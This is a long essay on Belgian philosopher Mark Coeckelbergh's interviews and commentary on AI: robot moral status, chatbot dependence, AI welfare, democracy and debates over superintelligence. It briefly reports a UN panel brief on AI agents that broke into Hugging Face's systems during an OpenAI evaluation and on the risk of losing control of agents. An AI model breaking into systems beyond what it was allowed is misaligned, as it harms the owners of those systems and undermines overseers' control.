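# Mark Coeckelbergh's interviews, lectures and public commentary on AI

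## Who Coeckelbergh is and where he speaks

Mark Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher of technology who works on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. For more than fifteen years he has also discussed these subjects outside the university, in newspapers, on podcasts, radio and television, and in lectures to audiences including heart surgeons and government auditors. In February 2026 he joined a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

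Coeckelbergh was born in Leuven in 1975, studied political and social sciences there and philosophy at the University of East Anglia, and earned his doctorate in Birmingham. Since 2015 he has been professor of philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna. He holds a second chair in Prague, at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, where he leads a centre for environmental and technology ethics. Before Vienna, according to his *Bio*, he was a professor at De Montfort University in England and managed a Dutch research centre on ethics and technology. Among specialists he is best known for relational approaches to ethics, especially the view that how we should treat a being depends on how it appears to us and on our relations with it, not only on its inner properties.

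His recent talks and interviews draw mostly on five books:

- *AI Ethics* (2020) is an introduction to the field. The organisers of the Paraty literary festival in Brazil, where he spoke in 2024, present it in FLIP's *Mark Coeckelbergh* as an overview of the ethical issues that come with wide use of AI.
- *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022) takes the standard concepts of political philosophy, such as freedom, justice and power, and applies them to AI.
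- *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024) argues that AI, as companies and states now develop and use it, weakens the foundations of democracy, and then proposes changes.
- *Communicative AI* (2025), written with the American philosopher David Gunkel, asks what becomes of authorship and writing once large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce text.
- *Artificial Religion* (2026) is about the myths that surround AI and the power they serve.

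### The record of appearances

Coeckelbergh keeps much of the record himself. The *interviews* page on his website begins with a December 2007 profile in a Dutch university weekly and had 219 entries by early June 2026. The site's *opinion articles* page has 40 entries, dated from November 2009 to June 2025. His lectures are on the University of Vienna's *Talks* list, which includes both academic papers and public events and had 272 entries in August 2026.

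The interview entries are grouped by year below. Their subjects come from his titles and notes, but for the last few years he often names only the journalist and the outlet.

| Year | Entries | Subjects he names |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 | Profile of him as philosopher, painter, poet and musician |
| 2009 | 2 | People and robots |
| 2010 | 2 | Health care, the future of robotics |
| 2011 | 2 | Digital health care, nature |
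| 2012 | 1 | Humans and technology |
| 2013 | 10 | Drones, human vulnerability |
| 2014 | 2 | Drones |
| 2015 | 12 | Drones, sex robots, financial technology |
| 2016 | 7 | Robots in health care, automation |
| 2017 | 23 | Cryptocurrencies, Google, military robots |
| 2018 | 14 | Humanoid robots, voice assistants |
| 2019 | 9 | European ethics guidelines, facial recognition |
| 2020 | 20 | Coronavirus apps, European AI policy |
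| 2021 | 16 | The European Union's draft AI law |
| 2022 | 17 | Climate, brain implants, armed drones |
| 2023 | 34 | Chatbots, AI policy, the future of work |
| 2024 | 22 | Brain implants, his books |
| 2025 | 12 | Mostly none given |
| 2026 (to 5 June) | 13 | The UN panel; otherwise mostly none given |

These figures are rough, and the lists are incomplete. Counting entries understates some years, since one entry for April 2019 covers interviews with seven Austrian outlets and one for 2024 covers five newspaper pieces about the Paraty festival. It overstates others, since six of the twenty entries for 2020 are articles, a letter and a book recommendation, and two of the thirteen for 2026 are probably the same UN interview. The interview page has nothing for 2008 and the opinion page has nothing for 2019 or 2021, which could be quiet years or missing entries.

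Even so, his subjects clearly change over time. At least six of the ten entries for 2013 are about drones. In 2015 CNN asked him whether it is cruel to kick a robot dog, and in 2016 Austrian radio asked him about robots in health care. Chatbots first appear in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and that year has the most entries. For 2026, the University of Vienna's publication list has an interview with Intercept Brasil on how AI opens the way for "technofascism", his term for fascist mechanisms that return strengthened by digital technology, and one with the Vienna daily *Die Presse* on the "techno-fascist" dreams of the billionaires behind Palantir, an American data company.

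Quite a lot of this change seems to be in what journalists ask Coeckelbergh, rather than in Coeckelbergh himself. Five interviews within a month in spring 2021 are about the European Union's draft law on AI, which the European Commission had just published. Belgian radio called him in 2020 about the coronavirus in Austria, and again about the terror attack in Vienna, presumably mainly because he lived there. His opinion articles, where he had more say over the subject, are political from the start. The earliest on his list, in *De Volkskrant* in 2009, is about the choice of a president for the European Union, and another, in the *Guardian* in 2010, is about the shared blame for an oil spill. Neither title mentions robots. The later interviews on political power may therefore be less of a turn than the table suggests, since he was already writing about politics before editors began to ask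 him about it.

### Lecture, interview, opinion article

Coeckelbergh's tone varies with the format, as his visit to Leuven in the spring of 2026 illustrates. He had come to lecture on the ethical and political implications of AI, and the journalist Elisa Hulstaert interviewed him there for the Belgian weekly *Knack*. In the interview of 1 April 2026, *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* ("Europe must not try to copy Silicon Valley"), he said that he had received daily invitations to speak about AI since the launch of ChatGPT and was rather overworked. He called the lecture mostly a class, with a lot of explaining and somewhat less taking of positions.

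The night before the interview, Coeckelbergh had been much blunter on X. He shared a video in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagines private companies supplying AI through a meter, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh replied that he saw a future in which "we" do not allow people like Altman to make money from our common knowledge, intelligence and communication. In the interview he was less blunt than in the post, but blunter than in the lecture. Asked about Altman, he argued that one man can say far-reaching things about the future of society and then shape that future without democratic control.

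The titles on his lists differ in a similar way. Opinion articles tend to make a demand in the headline, such as "Tenemos que democratizar la IA" ("We have to democratise AI") in the Spanish daily *ABC* or "Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics" in *Der Tagesspiegel*. Ten of the forty articles have co-authors. Lectures have titles such as "AI in Medicine: Ethical and Philosophical Challenges", which he gave to Belgian and Dutch chest surgeons in November 2025. He also reuses lecture titles. He used "Artificial Intelligence, Democracy, and the Common Good" at a business and university forum in Japan that same month and, barely altered, at a conference on "Postdigital Backlash" in June 2026.

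Podcasts and printed conversations give him more room, and sometimes an academic to talk to. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed him in 2017 on robots and "the tragedy of automation", and the Spanish political scientist Juan Ignacio Criado discussed the themes of *AI Ethics* with him in their *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?* ("What kind of cyborgs do we want to be?"), published in 2023. A newspaper interview is more of a joint product, because the journalist picks the questions and cuts the answers, an editor usually writes the headline, and his words may be translated (Czech television dubbed him). His university's publication list names the journalist as his co-author on such interviews. His own articles and books are therefore a safer guide to the wording of his claims. The interviews are more useful for seeing how he responds when pressed.

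### Neither neutral nor fated

Two premises underlie nearly everything Coeckelbergh says in public. The first is that technology is not politically neutral. He and two colleagues used this as a headline in *Knack* in 2018, "Techniek is nooit neutraal" ("Technology is never neutral"). He repeated the point to Hulstaert eight years later, saying that technology creates new possibilities but also new power relations and new dependencies. The opposite view is that a tool is only a tool, and any praise or blame belongs to its user. When Hulstaert asked whether AI is addictive, Coeckelbergh brought up e-mail, which once looked like a liberation but now puts many people under constant pressure, because others expect more of them when work can go faster. He did not present this as an argument about neutrality, but it fits the premise, since no individual user decided on that result. He expects something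 similar from AI, which makes it very tempting to hand tasks over, and he admitted that he struggles with the temptation himself.

The second premise is that technology does not determine its own outcome. Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that he is not a technological determinist, someone who believes that technology develops by its own logic and determines what society becomes. In his account, technology is the result of human choices and "no force of nature", and people can intervene together. He does think AI can strengthen authoritarian tendencies on a scale that was not possible before.

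Together, the two premises lead to his main practical demand, that ethics should be part of development from the beginning and not only arrive afterwards as regulation. If technology were neutral, there would be no reason to worry about how companies design it, and if its course were fixed, worrying would change nothing. The premises also explain why he qualifies the title *Why AI Undermines Democracy*, which sounds determinist, as if AI were harmful by nature. When the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) interviewed him in March 2026 for *Belgian philosopher*, he began his answer on the book with "As it's currently used and developed".

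This middle position is hard to test. The claim that AI can strengthen a tendency without making any result certain is compatible with almost any outcome. It becomes informative only when Coeckelbergh says which mechanism is at work and how strong it is, which is hard to do in a short interview.

### The adviser and the panel

Coeckelbergh also advises governments. In Austria he has advised the national UNESCO commission and sat on a council for robotics and AI, and in Belgium he has served on a federal committee on data and AI. His best-known earlier role was in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in 2018 and which published its non-binding ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019. He explained the guidelines to the Austrian press on the day they appeared and the day after. A year later he and the German philosopher Thomas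 Metzinger, another member of the group, wrote the *Tagesspiegel* article asking Europe for more guts. In 2026 he told Hulstaert that the Commission was weakening its rules again while the power of the big technology companies kept growing, and that Europe would in any case have to build its own technology because regulation alone is not enough.

His newest appointment is to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Several UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its forty places, and members serve for three years. In *Knack*, Coeckelbergh compared it to the UN's climate panel, saying that its members write no laws but try to supply the knowledge on which global policy can build. He has long argued for global governance of AI, but he told UNRIC that binding rules were unlikely "any time soon", though worth preparing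 for, and that the panel would emphasize scientific expertise more than governance. His prediction about binding rules has held so far. *OpenAI y Anthropic advierten ante la ONU* (Luis A., 2026), published on a Spanish technology site, reports that the United States opposed worldwide regulation of AI at the UN in September 2026.

His one open complaint is that the panel leaves out military uses of AI. He told Hulstaert that he had criticised this internally, because part of the picture is missing without the military side, and added that it "apparently" does not fall within the mandate. The gap must seem particularly odd to him, since journalists first came to him in any number about drones, and he wrote opinion articles on killer robots in 2014, 2017 and 2018. Still, one would expect such a gap in a body that states create. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of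 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels have to balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy, and that they lose authority when they fail to.

The panel has published two main documents since he spoke. The first, a preliminary report, came out on 1 July 2026. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel gives the central warning that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. The findings cover seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and none of the headings mentions the military. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", much as Coeckelbergh had said it would be. Some passages are close to his own themes. The panel writes that persuasive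 and misleading content can weaken the shared reality that democratic deliberation needs, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. Forty people produced the report, and the text doesn't show whether he contributed to those passages.

The second document followed on 21 September. It is a thematic brief on AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, and on the risk that humans lose control of such agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

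Journalists now also introduce him by his UN role. Five days after the brief came out, the Spanish news site *elDiario.es* published an interview with him by del Castillo (2026), titled *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* ("The philosopher who advises the UN on AI"). The label is accurate, but it can suggest that he speaks for the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, and none of them has to endorse every point in the panel's report, so what Coeckelbergh says in a newspaper is his own view.

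## Robots and chatbots that seem like persons

In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics, which Google had bought two years earlier, released a video of Spot, a four-legged robot weighing about 73 kilograms. Employees kick it in the side to show how hard it is to knock over, and it staggers and recovers. They smile as they kick it, as CNN Money's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) noted. Many viewers felt sorry for the robot. Küster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, quote one who asked what "those poor robots" had ever done to the company. The animal rights organisation PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find the very idea of such violence inappropriate.

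A few days later CNN asked whether it is cruel to kick a robot dog. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that it would be unethical only if the robot could feel pain, according to HotAir's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015), which reprints part of the article. But he added that people who treat a lifelike thing cruelly are more likely to treat a living thing that way. CNN also interviewed Coeckelbergh, who returned to the question in a plenary lecture, *Is It Wrong to Kick a Robot?*, and in *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018), a paper that opens with the example of Spot and sets out at length an answer that is neither yes nor no. He thinks that the people who pitied Spot were responding to something philosophers should take seriously, and that the usual ways of settling the question are too quick.

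### Three claims about kicking robots

Arguments about robot abuse tend to run together three claims, and Coeckelbergh has a different attitude to each.

Since 2010 Coeckelbergh has argued that rights are only the strongest form of moral consideration, and that something weaker may suit the social robots people live with. He doesn't make the bolder claim that robots have rights. He tried out the phrase "soft rights" for robots that take part in social life, but immediately doubted it because it suggests that ordinary rights set the standard. He also thinks it makes little sense to discuss the rights of robots in general, since people relate quite differently to a companion robot and a factory arm.

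Another argument is that mistreating a robot is bad for the person who does it. This goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a man who has his old dog shot breaks no duty to the dog but damages his own humane qualities. Coeckelbergh prefers a version from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character. On this view, someone who habitually abuses robots is practising a vice, whether or not the robot feels anything. In 2018 he called this "probably the strongest ethical argument for not mistreating robots".

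Coeckelbergh says that abusing a robot harms a person's character whether or not that person goes on to hurt anybody. Sharkey's remark, by contrast, is a prediction about behaviour. The prediction has some appeal. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, a Monash Lens article for general readers, the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that the advertising industry depends on changing behaviour by linking representations of things with pleasure. Coeckelbergh doesn't want to rely on the prediction because he expects the evidence about robots to be as controversial as the evidence that violent video games desensitise players to real violence, which has long been disputed.

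This protects the argument from contrary evidence, but it also makes the harm hard to specify. Three years later, in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) wrote that a virtue with no consequences in the real world would seem morally irrelevant. If that holds for virtues, it presumably holds for vices too, and then the argument does need evidence of what kicking robots leads to.

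His own, third claim is that we cannot determine a being's moral status simply from its inner properties. This is compatible with the character argument, but he thinks that argument misses something because it is only about humans. If compassion matters because it makes someone a better person, that person could perhaps practise it on one pet and neglect every other animal.

### Properties and relations

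On the properties view of moral status, a being deserves moral consideration because of its properties, such as the capacity to suffer. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, calls this the "standard" approach and reconstructs it as a deduction: all conscious beings have moral rights, this being is conscious, therefore it has moral rights. A robot does not meet the second premise, so the argument gives it no moral rights.

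Coeckelbergh doubts that we know which property gives a being moral standing, or that we can reliably tell who has it. Philosophers disagree about the property, with some choosing reason and others sentience, and people in the past confidently denied moral standing to slaves and animals. Nobody can look into an animal's head, and scientists keep discovering new things about fish and plants. Small children and people who are asleep are also a problem for the view that moral standing depends on such a property, since they lack capacities on which theories have based human status.

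His deeper complaint is that the procedure creates distance. It reduces a being to a few relevant features, examined from no particular standpoint, whereas people meet a particular dog or robot in a particular situation.

The doubts about knowledge are reasonable, but they aren't enough to support his conclusion. If people have often been wrong about which beings can suffer, that is a reason to investigate more carefully, not to decide that suffering is the wrong thing to look for. The history of how people have treated animals even gives some support to the properties view, since people came to treat animals better partly because they learned how much animals can feel.

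Coeckelbergh's alternative, the relational view of moral status, starts from appearances and relations. An entity's features still count, but as people experience them. He takes this idea from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies things as they appear in experience, and concludes that moral status results from a relation and is not a fact people establish beforehand.

Coeckelbergh finds support in psychology. In a 2015 experiment, Suzuki and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a finger about to be cut with a knife. People responded more strongly to the human hands, but the researchers interpreted the responses to both as empathic. The American robot ethicist Kate Darling asked people to smash hexbugs, small toy robots that don't look human. Participants hesitated significantly more when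 she had introduced the robot with a personal name or a lifelike backstory. Coeckelbergh infers that, as a description of what happens, a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and to it. An individual can't change this at will, because the culture already has established ways of speaking, and at present these mostly class robots as things.

The word "description" matters because Darling's experiment shows what makes people hesitate, and people can hesitate for bad reasons. When Coeckelbergh turns to what people ought to do, he mainly recommends being less certain, more patient and more cautious. He has said since 2010 that obligations to robots can't be worked out apart from particular relations, and that opponents of robot rights could use his approach too, provided they argue from social relations. He gives no verdict on whether an engineer at Boston Dynamics should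 kick Spot again.

### Sex robots, a podcast and *Blade Runner*

Coeckelbergh has sometimes sounded much more definite in the press. In September 2015 he and the philosopher Katleen Gabriels published an article in the Dutch newspaper *NRC.Next* headlined "Niets mis met een robot in bed" ("Nothing wrong with a robot in bed"). Within a week, the *Leicester Mercury* interviewed him about his comments on a campaign to ban sex robots.

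The headline, which may be an editor's, fits awkwardly with his academic work. Supporters of a ban could easily use the character argument: if kicking a robot dog trains cruelty, sex with a machine that can't refuse might also affect a person's character. The relational view doesn't support "nothing wrong" either, at least not in general, because any judgment would first depend on a particular person's relation with the robot and its context. It does give him a reason to resist a blanket ban, the same one he has for resisting blanket robot rights. Journalists kept returning to the subject, and Coeckelbergh lists interviews on sex robots with *De Morgen* in 2016 and *El Mundo* in 2022.

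By November 2022 moral standing was one topic among many. Byford and Coeckelbergh's *The Politics of AI with Mark Coeckelbergh* (2022), an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast, also covers interfaces between robots and animals, the energy that AI uses, and global governance. Coeckelbergh returned to moral standing in February 2026, the month he joined the UN panel, with a talk about how to define life and whether AI and robots have rights. The University of Vienna lists the talk under a title that begins "Dreams of Electric Sheep and Blade Runners", which alludes to Philip K. Dick's novel about androids and the film based on it, in which hunters use a test of empathy to tell androids from humans. The story suits Coeckelbergh's purposes because the test looks for an inner property, and the film's hunter falls in love with an android who has failed it.

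### Beings nobody cares about

The most obvious objection to the relational view is that it gives no moral standing to beings nobody cares about. A stray dog that no human has met can still be in pain. The view also seems to grant moral standing too widely, since a machine could gain it by groaning convincingly.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who has written several articles with Coeckelbergh, criticises the approach in "Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights", a chapter in Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022). "Neo-anthropocentric" means human-centred in a new way. If a robot's or an animal's status depends on its relations with humans, humans are still at the centre, even though Coeckelbergh wants to avoid measuring other beings by human standards.

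Coeckelbergh's papers contain a partial answer about exclusion, since he doesn't ask people to accept whatever relations they happen to have. In 2010 he proposed comparing how people treat pigs in industrial meat production with how they treat their pets, instead of asking what kind of animal a pig is. This is a good way to expose an inconsistency, but people could also remove the inconsistency by treating pets as badly as pigs. It seems obvious that they should treat pigs better instead, and the most likely reason is that pigs can suffer, which is a property of the pigs.

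Coeckelbergh's answer about appearances has a similar weakness. He discusses *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by the artists Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers in which metal machines groan and seem to be in pain. He answers the objection that this suffering is fake by asking how sure anyone can be about the suffering of humans and animals. He suggests responding to the machine "just in case the suffering is real". But this implies that real suffering is what matters and that the appearance is only evidence of it. Here it is poor evidence, because the artists say openly that they built the machines to induce empathy.

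His most direct exchange with a critic is with Sparrow, about character. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow discusses the Spot video, which by then had some 20 million views. He argues that cruelty to a robot can be a vice although kindness to a robot is not a virtue. He reasons that kindness requires practical wisdom, and that a wise person directs kindness at creatures that can benefit. He makes an exception for people who can be forgiven for mistaking the robot for a real animal or person.

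Coeckelbergh replied that Sparrow can't require knowledge of the world for virtue but not for vice, because a vicious person has to do wrong deliberately. He also asked how many false beliefs it takes to spoil an act of kindness. People have plenty of false beliefs about their pets, and it would be strange if one of them meant that kindness to the pet no longer counted. Sparrow could answer that the only belief that matters is that the creature can benefit. Coeckelbergh anticipated something like this and gave the example of a person who is kind to a robot simply because they believe kindness leads to more kindness. He also considered whether people could practise kindness on robots now to be kind to humans later, though he found the assumptions behind this problematic.

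Coeckelbergh's reply to Sparrow is stronger on vice than on kindness. Someone who kicks the robot dog Spot knowing that it is a machine is no more confused about the world than someone who pats it, so Sparrow needs a further reason to blame the first person without praising the second. But the reply doesn't refute Sparrow's main point, that a robot doesn't benefit from kindness.

### Chatbots and dependence

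Coeckelbergh had long argued that language helps turn a machine into something like another person, and chatbots, unlike Spot, use language. After the release of ChatGPT, interest in the subject was no longer limited to robot enthusiasts. On 29 March 2023, Coeckelbergh published an opinion article on chatbots with the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and three others. It appeared that day in Dutch in *Knack* and in French in *La Libre*, so it reached both of Belgium's large language communities.

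In March 2026, UNRIC asked Coeckelbergh which risk of AI was the biggest. He said that he had concentrated on the political risks, but that addiction and dependence were a big risk too. He was less worried about AI becoming conscious or taking over. He expected things to get worse for children, people with mental health problems and people who are very lonely as chatbots become more convincing in "having the appearance of a person". He gave no figures for how many people are affected.

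Coeckelbergh thought philosophers could learn from Spot's apparent suffering, but he treats chatbots' appearance of being persons as a hazard. The two positions are compatible, because the relational view never implied that every relation with a machine is good, and from the start he wanted people to ask how they should shape such relations. Pitying a robot dog for the length of a video also has little effect on a person's life, while a lonely person may come to organise whole evenings around a chatbot. But in his warning about chatbots, he considers the relation bad because of its effect on the human. He found this kind of reasoning incomplete in the character argument because it leaves the machine out.

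Chatbots also raise a difficulty that was easier to overlook with Spot. Darling could make people hesitate by giving a toy a name and a story, and a company can do the same for its chatbot. If moral standing depends on how people talk about a thing and to it, a company could manufacture it and would have a commercial reason to do so. Coeckelbergh knows that people stage such appearances. His *journal articles* page lists a 2020 paper with Jaana Parviainen on the humanoid robot Sophia, whose title refers to "political performances for the social robotics market". To account for this, a relational view would need a way to discount appearances that somebody is paid to produce. The obvious way is to check whether the chatbot has the properties it appears to have, but that would make moral standing depend on properties again.

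### AI welfare

AI welfare is the idea that AI systems may have interests of their own that people should protect. The case for it usually starts from the properties view and appeals to consistency. If humans and animals deserve consideration because they can suffer, a machine that could suffer would deserve it too, and refusing it would be a prejudice like the one the philosopher Peter Singer sees in how people treat animals. David Levy, a writer on human-robot relationships, argued as early as 2009 that robots with artificial consciousness should have rights. Someone can support AI welfare without believing that any existing system is conscious. If one might be, now or fairly soon, and ignoring its interests could do serious harm, some precautions are worth taking before anyone is sure.

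In 2025 Coeckelbergh took the other side, publishing a paper against AI welfare in *AI Magazine* with Dorsch and seven other co-authors. He lists it as "Why Care Practices Should Prioritize Living Beings Over AI". The title makes a claim about priority, which is weaker than saying that AI could never have interests. Someone could accept that a future machine might suffer and still hold that sick people and neglected animals should come first while time and money for care are short. Supporters of AI welfare could agree with much of this. The dispute would then be about whether precautions for AI that need little time or money take anything away from the living.

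Only half of the paper's title fits the relational view. "Care practices" is relational language, since it refers to what people do for one another and not to a list of capacities. But "living" describes what a being is, and ranking beings by whether they are alive, before anyone has met them, looks very much like the procedure Coeckelbergh has criticised since 2010. People's relations don't follow the division between living and non-living either, as someone may talk to a chatbot every night and never think about the hens that lay their eggs. He could reply that life is itself relational, because living things depend on one another and on their surroundings, and his 2010 argument did borrow from ecology. But the "social ecology" he sketched then explicitly allowed for some robots, provided that they took part in social life, and many chatbots now do.

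The paper is even harder to reconcile with his 2018 advice to respond "just in case the suffering is real", which is very close to the reasoning behind AI welfare. Perhaps the difference is that a programme to protect the interests of chatbots might take something away from others, while a moment's sympathy for a groaning installation does not. He may also have changed his mind, or accepted a compromise with eight co-authors.

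The priority is not new for him. He wrote about animal rights with Gunkel for an American public radio station in 2015, and in 2024 he and Leonie Bossert published an article on how AI can alienate people from animals. The priority also fits his recent worry about dependence. If a chatbot's resemblance to a person is already a danger to lonely people, he has a practical reason to be wary of telling them that it may also have feelings.

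## Superintelligence, hype and the question of who is in control

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Two days later WIRED published an essay by Coeckelbergh called "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem". Hawking was describing existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The title allows that this could happen, without calling it unlikely, but ranks another problem above it.

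In his 2013 newspaper articles, Coeckelbergh mostly wrote about the weak spots that people acquire with new technology. His list includes one in *Trouw*, with a headline about progress always creating a new Achilles heel, and one in *De Volkskrant* about drone pilots, whose work stops feeling like a PlayStation game once they have seen the bodies. Problems like these don't depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. By 2023 he had taken the more political view that the main problem is who controls AI, and he has held it since.

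### The call for a pause

He gave that answer in an interview about an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, to allow time to establish safety protocols. The computer scientist Stuart Russell headed the list of signatories, which also included Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 4 April the Spanish daily *El Mundo* gave the subject three pages. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* ("How to regulate the rise of AI"), Terrasa (2023) reported the dispute and interviewed Coeckelbergh, whose book on the political philosophy of AI had just come out in Spanish.

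Coeckelbergh thought a moratorium on AI was a poor policy, but he opposed it less strongly than the headlines suggest. According to the headline above his interview, a moratorium "makes no sense". In the text he calls it "questionable" whether one makes sense, because people will find ways around it, and later says that it isn't the best way to deal with these problems. The opening headline, "Frenar el desarrollo no es la solución" ("Slowing development is not the solution"), echoes another interviewee, José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines.

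He was much less cautious in criticising the letter's premises. He said the letter fitted a "transhumanist exaggeration" of AI and a long-term narrative he did not share. Transhumanists want to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, and he had co-signed an article against them in a Swiss newspaper in 2017. He said "We don't need science fiction" and did not believe that AI would develop into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

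Terrasa then asked Coeckelbergh the letter's most dramatic question, whether humans could really lose control of their civilisation. He answered that people have always feared chaos and loss of control, and that humans do not lose control when the technology is properly regulated. He said people should worry about AI staying in the hands of the big technology companies, with the letter's signatories influencing its future. He called them "part of the problem, not of the solution".

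Some of this criticism does not fit the letter well. The first question *El Mundo* quotes from it is whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda and falsehood, which is very close to Coeckelbergh's own concern. Ulises Cortés, a signatory who works at Barcelona's supercomputing centre, told the paper that the quality of truth would fall quickly and that this would enormously damage democracy. Neither Cortés nor Russell runs a technology company. The charge fits Musk better, since he had set up his own AI company that same month.

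The reply about regulation is also less reassuring than it sounds. If "properly" means "well enough to prevent a loss of control", the claim is true by definition. Otherwise it assumes that regulators know which rules would work, and on the previous page the Argentine computer scientist Guillermo Simari says that nobody has scientific knowledge of how these systems behave. But Coeckelbergh's practical proposals don't depend on the claim. He asked for independent audits and more money for independent research, and people who fear a takeover could support both.

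### From magic to religion

Less than six weeks later the Spanish daily *ABC* published Coeckelbergh's article "La magia de la inteligencia artificial" ("The magic of artificial intelligence"). He had already used the image of magic that January, in a *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* article under the headline that no digital magic wand will save us from the energy and climate crisis. The image is useful to a critic of AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or will soon do that go beyond the evidence. People who take a machine for magic expect too much from it and are less likely to ask who built it and who earns from it.

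In his latest book, *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) traces such expectations to Western religious culture and to existential needs that predate computers, which he argues shape how people think about AI. He calls these inherited patterns of thinking the cultural "grammar" of AI. Speakers follow a grammar mostly without noticing, so on this account an engineer who has never been religious can still imagine AI as a creation that turns on its maker, or as a power that will save or judge us. Critics of AI myths usually point to the technology's limits or to the interests of large companies. Coeckelbergh wants to add an explanation of why the myths appeal to people, including those with no financial stake in AI.

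The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026) describes a techno-religion in Silicon Valley in which God is "not found, but made", in the form of data systems that are present everywhere and can do anything. The essay calls this counterintuitive, because sociologists have tended to assume that technology and religion are opposed. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises tech "prophets" who present a god-like superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The religious reading is most useful to Coeckelbergh on this point, because he rejects technological determinism, and treating superintelligence as a prophecy implies that citizens have nothing to decide.

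It is harder to judge from the book's reception how original the thesis is and how well it holds up. Penguin Random House prints praise from Robert Geraci and from Charles Ess, who says that religious traditions "fundamentally shape" the hopes and fears in the debate. Both men were already sympathetic to the idea. Geraci's own *Apocalyptic AI* had made a related case years before, and Ess was another signatory of the 2017 article against transhumanism.

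One objection is that an idea's religious origin does not make it false. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who first proposed what we now call the Big Bang, was a Catholic priest. Some colleagues were suspicious of his theory because it resembled Genesis, but the universe did expand from a hot, dense state.

A defender of the book could answer that the origins of a belief matter when little else supports it. If people expect a superintelligence mainly because they grew up with stories about an almighty being, their confidence reflects those stories and is little evidence about computers. I think this is a fair reason to distrust confident prophecies of doom or paradise. But the argument weakens as other evidence comes in, and it also applies to critics, since a story about false prophets leading people astray for money is at least as biblical as one about the end of the world.

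In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV made an openly religious argument about AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which took AI as its central subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who worries about existential risk, welcomed it in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He credited the Pope with seeing many of the risks, "albeit not all", and hoped that the Church would join an alliance against leading AI companies that are gambling with our future. People can agree with the Pope about the companies without sharing his theology, and the case for worrying about superintelligence still needs an answer even when all the religious imagery is removed.

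### "Not so much" about taking over

By 2026 Coeckelbergh had softened his wording. He told UNRIC in March that the risk was "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over". Here he ranks these dangers below others without denying them, which is closer to the WIRED title than to the *El Mundo* interview. He also conflates becoming conscious with taking over, although a system could escape human control without being conscious, as a virus does.

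In September he was even sharper, telling del Castillo that "we must regain control" from the "tech bros", not from AI. According to the headline, he warned that the vast majority will lose out if we don't act now.

Other writers made similar arguments that autumn. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* ("Containing Silicon Valley and other difficult undertakings"), argued that the true danger is the elite that controls AI, which stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that it can act without regulation. The British science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry.

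Coeckelbergh often makes three claims together, though they need different evidence: that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, that an AI takeover is unlikely, and that corporate power matters whether or not a takeover is likely.

### Does the apocalypse distract people?

Ball (2026) makes the first claim in his headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Coeckelbergh, more politely, told *El Mundo* that people should concentrate on present risks. He also complained that the media care more about what someone like Musk says than about researchers who have thought about these issues for years.

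The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, reported harms it already causes, or described its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

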